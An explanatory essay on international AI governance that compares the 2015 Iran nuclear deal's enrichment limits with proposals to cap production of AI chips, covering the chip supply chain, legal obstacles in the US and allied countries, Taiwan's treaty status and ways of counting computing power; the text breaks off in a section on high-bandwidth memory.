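# Capping Iran's uranium enrichment and capping allied chip industries: where the comparison fails

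## The Iran nuclear deal and proposals to cap AI chip production

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, of July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for the lifting of economic sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium enriched to low levels fuels reactors, and further enrichment makes it usable in bombs. A chip production cap would be an agreed limit on the number or total computing power of AI chips made in a year, or on the capacity to make them. Data centers use these chips to train and run AI models. Some researchers who regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival have proposed such a cap, reasoning that the most capable models need very large numbers of AI chips and that only a few companies can produce them.

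Uranium enrichment and AI computing each have everyday uses and a feared one, and in each case the same equipment serves both. In either case, a limit on quantity gives the other parties more time to notice and respond if one breaks the agreement. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons for AI agreements in five international security regimes. They included the Iran deal in their history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the world's civilian nuclear sites.

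The JCPOA's negotiators were warier of comparisons. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran and the E3/EU+3 (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, with the European Union) agreed that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". They had other nuclear programs in mind, but their caution applies to chips too.

### What Iran gave up and what it received

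Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran raises the share of uranium-235 with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them in chains called cascades.

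The JCPOA limited this process in three ways. For ten years, Iran could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its first-generation model, the IR-1, at its main plant in Natanz. For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, and it had to keep its stockpile at that level under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Its stockpile before the deal was about 10,000 kg, according to the Center. Another 1,044 IR-1 machines stayed at a second site, Fordow, but they could not enrich uranium. Some would spin without it and the rest would stand idle. Some summaries include these machines and give the limit as 6,104.

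The deal limited Iran's centrifuges because they determine how fast it could enrich uranium, and limited its enrichment level and stockpile because they determine how much of the work for a bomb would already be done. Most of that work happens at low enrichment levels. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 3.67% means removing roughly 800 of the others, and going from there to 90% means removing fewer than 200 more. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. The permitted 300 kg held only about 7 kg of uranium-235, against the 25 kg that the IAEA uses as its rough measure for one bomb. If Iran had broken the deal, it would have had to make up the difference from natural uranium, using a reduced number of its oldest centrifuges.

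The negotiators' overall target was to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). Tehran maintains that it never had a weapons program.

Other provisions closed off ways around the limits. Iran agreed to put its surplus centrifuges into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring, to restrict research on newer models, and to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other route to a bomb. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge rotors for twenty years and the output of Iran's uranium ore plants for twenty-five. Nearly all the limits had end dates, and according to the agreement's preface, Iran's program would gradually grow into a commercial one. The other parties therefore accepted that Iranian enrichment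 would continue, in return for a delay and closer monitoring.

In exchange, the UN Security Council would terminate seven resolutions against Iran, and the European Union and the United States would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The relief covered oil, gas, petrochemicals, banking, shipping, car manufacturing and trade in gold, and the United States would also allow imports of Iranian carpets. The main relief was to take effect when the IAEA verified that Iran had carried out its agreed steps, so neither side had to go first. The deal has since collapsed. The United States left in 2018, Iran began breaching the limits in 2019, and UN sanctions returned in 2025.

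### How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI chip is an assembly of several chips. One or more processor dies at the center, also called logic dies, do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around them supply data fast enough to keep them running. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor dies and the memory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the main companies that sell or use the finished product, design their chips and pay other companies to make them.

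AI chips are made in fabs, factories that build circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. The finest layers need lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Most of the fabs that use these machines for AI chips belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes wafers to other companies' designs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers.

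TSMC has a smaller but growing share of the wider contract chipmaking business, which includes older processes. Its share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which drew on the Taipei research firm TrendForce. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), using the same survey, put Samsung second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, third with 5.4%. A cap that bound only US partners would leave SMIC free to grow.

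Memory comes from three companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, not company accounts, to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). Either way, the two Korean companies together hold more than four-fifths of the market.

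The supply chain returns to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's CoWoS process sets processor and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon with wiring dense enough to connect them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Demand has exceeded even that capacity, and orders have spilled over to Taiwan's SPIL and to the American companies Amkor and Intel, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026). A processor die leaves the fab roughly sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before shipping.

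The steps of chip production depend on AI to very different degrees. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all the world's HBM and some 80 to 85% of CoWoS packaging, but only about 11% of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking gear took much of the remaining wafers. HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

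Four places therefore matter most to a cap and are the producer states in this comparison. Taiwan makes the processors and does most of the packaging, and South Korea makes most of the memory. The United States has the designers, along with Micron, Intel and Amkor. Japan mainly supplies materials and manufacturing equipment. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan is a security partner without a formal defense treaty.

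### What the cap proposals say

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI far smarter than humans could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out draft treaty articles, with commentary, for a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The treaty would rely mainly on controlling how people use chips. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

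Article VI regulates chip production, mostly on the assumption that it will continue. A technical body would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor to its installation in a declared data center. Fabs that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible. Sales of finished chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, while sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the treaty's governing Executive Council. According to the commentary, the rules differ because a chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can keep producing for many.

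The cap is set out in the short seventh paragraph, which says "the Executive Council may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to keep members from building up enough production capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead, which arms controllers call breakout. Output under the limit should be enough to replace aging chips and allow modest growth for approved uses. This aim closely resembles the Iran deal's year-to-a-bomb target. In both agreements, the quantity matters because of what a party could do with it in the months after leaving.

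The word "may" means the paragraph permits a cap but does not require one. The paragraph contains no number, no rule for dividing a total among countries or companies, and no provision for compensating those who lose sales. It also limits output, although the worry is capacity. A fab running at half speed under a cap could return to full speed once the treaty collapsed, whereas Iran had to take its surplus centrifuges out of service and keep them under inspectors' monitoring. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, who decide by consensus. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have no vote on a limit that fell largely on their own factories unless the founders chose to admit them.

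MIRI's researchers considered a ban on all new AI chips but stopped short of proposing one. They wrote that a ban would be the alternative if monitoring proved impossible, but that it would mean losing the chips' harmless uses. A few months earlier, three of the same researchers had described such a ban in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They called it a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. The moratorium is attractive because it is simple to check. Rival states can tell fairly easily whether a fab is running, without looking inside anyone's data center. The three researchers rated the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready, but judged that inspecting a working fab, for instance to confirm that it makes no more than a set number of chips, would still take significant effort.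 By those ratings, a partial cap is harder to verify than a complete halt.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a different design, in which each producing country or bloc would set quotas for its own manufacturers of "high-performance AI chips". Their examples of producers were the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Governments would define the chips by measures such as computing density and memory bandwidth. An international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" would coordinate the totals, and governments could raise or lower them as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Chipmakers would need a license to produce above a threshold and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, which inspectors would compare with factory output. A company that cheated could lose its license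 or its access to lithography machines.

Al Ramiah and colleagues drew on two existing models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on estimates of legitimate need, and OPEC's members coordinate how much oil they pump. The drug agency legally restricts companies within one country to protect public health, whereas OPEC's members restrict their own output, largely because scarcer oil sells for more. Which model a chip alliance resembled would matter a great deal to the companies in it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix of incentives and penalties for chipmakers, but they give no figures for either.

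Few proposals for AI agreements would cap chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found production caps in only two, the MIRI draft and the quota plan, which Koopmanschap had helped to write. Most of the others would track chips and inspect their users without limiting how many chips factories make. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a complete halt to production was technically feasible because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers. But they did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

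A cap would most likely fail because of those problems. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume it either. No government appears to have adopted a cap on AI chip output as of early December 2026. Existing controls, such as the American restrictions that closed the Chinese market to advanced HBM after December 2024, restrict who may buy but do not limit total output.

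The Iran deal was adopted, despite its later troubles, and it relied on five elements. It bound a single government, which answered for its own enrichment plants. It limited something inspectors could measure in centrifuges, percentages and kilograms. Iran bore most of the burden of that limit. Sanctions helped secure Iran's consent as both pressure and inducement, since the powers that had imposed them could offer to lift them. Inspections and the threat of renewed penalties enforced the deal. A chip cap would need a counterpart to each element among friendly governments and private companies that are under no sanctions and whose factories are selling everything they can make.

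## Who would be bound: one government, or several states and their companies

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a state body whose head is one of the country's vice presidents, runs the centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow. The government that accepted the JCPOA's limits could therefore carry them out by ordering its own staff to disconnect machines. Hardliners in Iran's parliament opposed the deal, but no shareholder had a say in it, and no court had to calculate an owner's losses.

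Private investors own most of the companies that a chip cap would bind, and many of those investors are foreign. Foreigners have held roughly seven-tenths of TSMC's shares in recent years and about half of Samsung Electronics' and SK Hynix's. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. Neither stake is large enough for a government to set the company's output as a shareholder.

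The companies could not agree among themselves to make fewer chips, because competitors that limit output together usually break antitrust law. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices in the United States and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. A cap would need legislation or government orders in several countries, and the companies operate across those countries' borders. TSMC has fabs in Arizona and Japan, and Micron makes memory in Japan and Taiwan. An American statute would reach TSMC's Arizona plant but not its fabs in Taiwan. Anyone dividing a world total into national quotas would have to decide whether a chip counts toward the quota of the country of the factory, the manufacturer or the designer.

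### Who may limit output, and who must pay

In the United States, Congress can limit how much of a lawful product people make. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 restricted wheat growing, and in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had exceeded his allotment, even though he meant to use much of the extra wheat on his own farm. A president acting alone has less power. In 1952 the Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. Existing export controls cover sales abroad and would not obviously let a president limit how much memory Micron makes for U.S. customers, so a cap would most likely need a new law.

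Whether the government would then have to pay depends on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts treat seizing goods differently from restricting production. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that a federal program required them to hand over in some years to keep prices up. The Court added that a limit on production might cost a grower just as much without being the same kind of taking.

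When a rule only restricts what owners do with their property, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines to make miners and equipment available for metals the war effort needed more. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the mine owners nothing.

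The closest case to a chip cap comes from the nuclear industry. Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to extract plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter put commercial reprocessing off indefinitely, because separated plutonium is usable in bombs, and the plant never opened. Its owners sought $500 million, according to the trial judge, Yannello, who ruled against them in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. An appeals court agreed in February 1988, reasoning that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), the US Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, and the Court declined it. Another company also lost its case, although the halt had made useless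 the elaborate and costly fleet it had built to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, as Nichols (1988) recounted in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*.

A chipmaker would have better arguments for compensation than Barnwell's owners had. Their plant never received a license to operate, whereas fabs need no federal license to make AI chips and have been selling them for years. The federal government also subsidized Micron, TSMC and Intel to build American fabs under the CHIPS Act of 2022, so the companies could reasonably expect to run them. But a cap that left a fab free to make phone processors would destroy only part of its value, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Courts would probably uphold a partial cap without requiring compensation, though it is harder to predict how they would treat a long shutdown.

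South Korea's constitution protects owners more on paper than Japan's or Taiwan's. Article 23 requires just compensation when the state expropriates, uses or restricts private property out of public necessity. Article 126 bars the state from controlling the management of private companies, except where a statute allows it for urgent needs of defense or the economy. Japan's Article 29 lets the state take property for public use with just compensation, and in 1968 the country's Supreme Court accepted that an owner might claim directly under the article if the statute provided no compensation. Taiwan's constitution guarantees property without mentioning compensation and lets statutes restrict rights where the public interest requires it. But its constitutional court has held that the state should compensate people who bear a "special sacrifice" for the public. It is uncertain how these courts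 would treat a cap on a product that stayed legal.

South Korea and Taiwan might not need to regulate production. Their trade laws already let them license exports of sensitive goods, and nearly all the AI chips and HBM made in the two places are exported, so an export quota would act almost as a production cap. Foreign shareholders could still bring claims. The free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, for instance, lets American investors take South Korea to international arbitration over measures that amount to expropriation. Governments have often paid owners when they closed lawful industries, whether or not courts required it.

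### Taiwan: inspections without a treaty

Taiwan is the chip producer that matters most to a cap and the one least able to sign a treaty. On October 25, 1971, the UN General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognize the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative and to expel Taiwan's delegates (Tiezzi 2021, *Taiwan and the UN*). The United States broke off diplomatic relations in 1979. In January 2014 the White House told Congress that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining multilateral nonproliferation treaties. The same problem keeps it out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the four main export control groups.

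Taiwan can join some international bodies. It entered the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China. A chip agreement open to customs territories could also admit Taiwan if Beijing did not object.

Inspectors from the IAEA have also worked in Taiwan for more than fifty years, through an arrangement that depends on the United States. Washington supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel under a 1955 agreement and kept the right to check that Taiwan used them peacefully. In September 1964 the two governments and the IAEA signed an agreement that handed the checking to the agency, and in December 1971 they signed a new one that continued the arrangement. The IAEA published the 1971 agreement as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/158.

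Under the 1971 agreement, the IAEA keeps an inventory of the American-supplied items in Taiwan. The two governments jointly report each new transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The inventory also includes any plutonium that Taiwan produces in a listed reactor. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency can no longer do its job, the item comes off the inventory and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The agency may then share what it knows to help the United States use that right.

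The agreement came just in time, because the IAEA's Board recognized Beijing that same month. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported in March that the agency's lawyers considered the Taiwan agreements valid unless the Board decided otherwise. In April, Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, wrote that the agency was under American pressure and willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed. The agency set an inspection for October 23 to 25, partly at the request of Canada, a nuclear supplier to Taiwan, according to the Romanian Embassy in Vienna's *Telegram 078708* (1972). In November, Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*, reported that China had rejected any contact between the IAEA and Taiwan when Canadian diplomats sought its quiet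 approval for further visits.

The inspections continued anyway, even after China joined the agency, which the IAEA (2026) dates to January 1, 1984. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "Taiwan, China" in a footnote.

The arrangement also grew to cover all of Taiwan's nuclear material and equipment, whatever its origin. Australia, Canada, France and several other countries had to insist on safeguards for their nuclear exports but could not arrange them in Taiwan themselves, so they had their shipments treated as American. Taiwan eventually accepted the same treatment for the rest. In 1998 it agreed, by an exchange of letters, to the stronger inspections of the Additional Protocol. It did so sooner than most IAEA members, according to *IAEA* (2025), published by Taiwan's regulator,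 the Nuclear Safety Commission.

The current US–Taiwan agreement took effect on June 22, 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* (2025). Its parties are the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, two nominally unofficial bodies that stand in for embassies. The agreement bars enrichment and reprocessing in Taiwan and requires both offices' written consent for anyone there to make or import nuclear equipment. If IAEA inspections lapse, the United States may send its own inspectors.

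The legal form could probably work for fabs. The two offices signed a trade agreement in February 2026, so they already use it for commerce. Under a chip version, Taiwan would declare its AI chip output to an international inspectorate that it could not join, with the United States as the third party. Treating goods as American also has a rough parallel, since US export rules already claim authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

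Getting Taiwan's consent to a chip cap would be much harder. Taiwan imports all its nuclear fuel, and when the 2014 agreement went to Congress, American plants made every fuel assembly its reactors used. Accepting safeguards kept the fuel coming. With chips, Taiwan is the supplier and American companies are the customers, although its fabs do depend on foreign equipment. The nuclear promises also required little sacrifice by 2014. Taiwan had no enrichment plant and had not told Washington that it wanted one. The 1971 agreement required only peaceful use and did not limit quantities. Taiwan's nuclear agreements are a good precedent for letting inspectors into fabs, but they offer little help in persuading Taiwan to shrink its most valuable industry.

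American inspectors would be an awkward fallback in a fab because they could learn TSMC's manufacturing secrets while their government owned part of its rival Intel. Both sides promised in the 2014 nuclear agreement not to use its provisions to gain unfair commercial advantage, and a version for fabs would have to make that promise believable.

China's role could be an even bigger obstacle. In 1972 Beijing was outside the IAEA and could do little more than protest. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Beijing and Washington would set the limit jointly, so Taipei would be accepting controls on its factories from a government that claims its territory. Beijing would probably object to any text that treated Taiwan as a separate party. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers' influence to bring in nearly every other state, with sanctions available for holdouts, but they propose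 no specific solution for Taiwan.

### Limits for the countries that write them

The six powers that negotiated with Iran did not limit their own enrichment. Five of them had nuclear weapons, and the sixth, Germany, kept its commercial enrichment plant at Gronau. They also had the support of the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members all voted for Resolution 2231. The resolution supported the JCPOA and expressed a wish "to build a new relationship with Iran" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

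The Council could back a chip cap only if China and the United States both agreed, since each has a veto. Even then, a resolution would not formally bind Taiwan, which is not a UN member. Taiwan's government could promise to follow it, as it did for the Council's nuclear resolutions in a letter attached to the 2014 agreement.

A cap on AI chips would also bind the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry. Readers of Gwern's early essay on controlling chip factories, *Slowing Moore's Law*, saw the same difficulty in 2012. Moore's law is the long-running trend toward cheaper and denser chips. Gwern argued that governments could delay computer simulations of whole human brains by regulating the factories. Gwern reasoned that factories had become so few and expensive that production could not go underground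 as drug-making does, and that governments could enforce the rules with military force. The essay assessed whether such a policy could work, and Gwern declined to argue that anyone should adopt it.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called "see" objected that governments would never coordinate to stop Moore's law. Gwern answered that this should be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, since no rogue state had built a hydrogen bomb or improved on American and Russian designs. (North Korea probably tested a hydrogen bomb in 2017.) The commenter replied that the difficulty was political, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) put no controls on the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and those five gained from preventing others from getting them. Many of the countries best placed to build nuclear weapons already had some of the benefits through NATO's nuclear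 sharing. But ending Moore's law, in the commenter's view, would hurt every country that signed, including those that only buy computers. The commenter expected that the main chipmaking countries would never agree, and that China would press ahead even if they did.

Gwern stood by the comparison, noting that many people had wrongly predicted that nuclear weapons would spread to practically every country. Gwern argued that continuing Moore's law was harder than building a bomb, because a defector would have to keep improving on the best technology in the world. Producers also had less reason to defect, in Gwern's view, because chips are interchangeable goods whose makers earn little of the total benefit. Gwern doubted that China could catch up for decades without foreign suppliers.

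That reply is fairly strong on whether outsiders could be held back, but the commenter asked why the leading producers would restrain themselves. The NPT commits the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament, but it sets no numbers or dates. Gwern's point about profits is also outdated. AI chips have made Nvidia and TSMC two of the most profitable companies in the world, so their governments now have far more to lose from a cap than they did in 2012.

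Some later proposals keep the NPT's division between insiders and outsiders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries without approved safety rules. Belfield noted that the few main producers are all friendly to Washington, and thought they joined existing export controls because of alliance politics and shared worry about China. The agreement would restrict whom they sell to but not how much they make, which is much easier to accept than a production cap. Belfield expected excluded countries to resent the hierarchy, as they have resented the NPT's.

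Allies have objected to unequal rules before. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a draft NPT provision that imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA. The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980. It covered only inspections and exempted sites with direct national security significance. Japan and South Korea could reasonably demand that chip limits also bind American companies, but that would reduce sales for Micron and Intel.

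The allies would also want limits on China's fabs. Belfield argued that democratic allies should not be held back by safeguards that others ignore. It is unclear how many AI chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies across its whole range. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's 2026 output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power. These 2025 forecasts leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

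A gap of that size makes it hard to define equal treatment. Suppose Nvidia's suppliers make 100 units of computing power a year and Huawei's make 4. Freezing both at those levels, or cutting both by half, would keep the ratio at 25 to 1, and China would be agreeing not to catch up. A common ceiling of 20 units would cut the allied companies' output by 80% while letting Huawei's suppliers increase theirs fivefold. The parties could bargain over any ratio in between, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of any resulting cut.

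## What would be capped: plants with one product and fabs with many

A centrifuge plant makes enriched uranium and almost nothing else. One small exception was the part of Fordow that Iran was to convert, under the JCPOA, to separating stable isotopes of other elements for use in medicine and industry. A few numbers therefore describe a plant well enough for an arms control agreement: how many centrifuges of each model it runs, how much separative work they do, what enrichment level they reach and how much enriched uranium is in storage.

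Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and the degree of separation. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium. An IR-1 does a little under one SWU a year, so the 5,060 machines allowed at Natanz would have needed slightly more than a year. Using the permitted stockpile would have saved some of that work, bringing the time close to the negotiators' one-year target.

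Inspectors can also infer a good deal about purpose from the enrichment level. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and none needs 90%. The level is an imperfect guide, because some research reactors and the US Navy's submarines use highly enriched uranium. Still, enrichment changes one material along a single scale that inspectors can measure.

No such scale exists for a fab. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while phones brought in 22%, connected devices 5% and cars 4% (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). AI chips' share was below 66% because the category also includes processors for PCs and servers.

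The same machines make many of these products. The main difference between a phone processor and an AI processor on the same line is the set of masks, the stencils through which lithography machines print each layer. Owners can also move equipment between process generations, called nodes, which have nominal sizes such as 5 nm and 3 nm. On the July call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company was converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm in Taiwan and sharing capacity flexibly among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. A fab under a limit on AI chips alone would keep making other chips, which would reduce its owner's losses.

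### Counting chips and counting computing power

A cap on chip production could limit either the number of AI chips or their total computing power, and the two limits would soon allow different amounts of production. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Koopmanschap and Barten mention TPP as a possible unit for AI agreements, alongside a count of operations and operations per second.

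Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. Its B200, from 2024, has between 36,000 and 40,000, depending on the version. If a cap allows a million AI chips a year, the industry can switch entirely from H100s to B200s and more than double the computing power it adds each year. If the cap instead allows the computing power of a million H100s, the industry can make only 400,000 to 440,000 B200s. Most of the B200's gain comes from joining two large processor dies where the H100 has one, and the rest comes from better design.

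Counting centrifuges alone would not have capped Iran's enrichment capacity, because newer models do several times the work of an IR-1. The JCPOA therefore specified the model as well as the number, and Iran agreed to remove about 1,000 of the more capable IR-2m machines it had already installed at Natanz. A chip cap could likewise specify the H100, but that would freeze the design as well as the quantity, and Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two.

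A cap on computing power avoids that freeze, but officials then have to rate every new chip, and designers adapt to the rating. The first US limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and a set connection speed to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later the US government dropped the connection test, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Running a trained model depends heavily on memory speed. In April 2025 the government required export licenses for the H20 as well.

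The right number for a chip cap is also unclear. For enrichment, negotiators can work back from the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235. Scher and colleagues, who count computing power in H100-equivalents, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set their training limits to err on the low side.

### Processor wafers

Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs made roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nm processes in the twelve months that supplied 2025's AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of them for AI chips, or some 400,000 wafers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang forecast a far higher share for AI, at just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

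Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. Epoch AI counted only AI chips and included the older 5 nm lines. Chiam and colleagues looked only at 3 nm, the process to which the main AI chip families are moving this year, but included the general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking chips used alongside AI chips in data centers. Negotiators would have to decide whether a cap covers those chips too. Wei said that AI agents were increasing the need for CPUs in AI data centers. A cap on AI chips alone would not restrict those CPUs.

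Most of the other 3 nm wafers become processors for phones and PCs, including Apple's iPhone and Mac chips, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's phone chips and some of Intel's laptop chips. TSMC had capacity for 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026 but could not fill its orders, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026).

A limit on wafers accounts for larger dies, because a larger die takes up more of the wafer. It does not account for increases in density or in yield, the share of dies that work, which usually improves as a process matures. TSMC expects its A14 process, which should enter volume production in 2028, to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than its 2 nm process does. Computing power would therefore still rise under a wafer limit, though more slowly than under a limit on the number of chips.

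Inspectors would also have to tell AI wafers from other wafers, which would give chipmakers a reason to mislabel them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded the American TPP limit as revised in October 2023, and the company brought out a slightly slower 4090 D for China. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and CPUs out of their analysis and say that further research should determine whether those chips could also be used to break an agreement. Buyers can also combine many weaker chips to make up for a lack of stronger ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls rest on the assumption that someone can prevent this, but provide no means of doing so.

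Fabs could make more AI chips by using wafers now meant for phones. Chiam and colleagues estimated phone makers' 3 nm wafers for 2026 at 437,000. They calculated that moving a quarter of these to AI would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if enough memory and packaging were available. Since the same wafers make about twice as many Google chips as Nvidia chips, a cap on the number of chips would restrict Google more than a cap on wafers would.

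### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The dies are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones and computers, and are made in the same fabs as ordinary DRAM. Only the wiring and stacking steps are specific to HBM. AI chips use nearly all HBM, so a limit on it would directly affect few other products, and manufacturers could use the spare wafers for ordinary memory.

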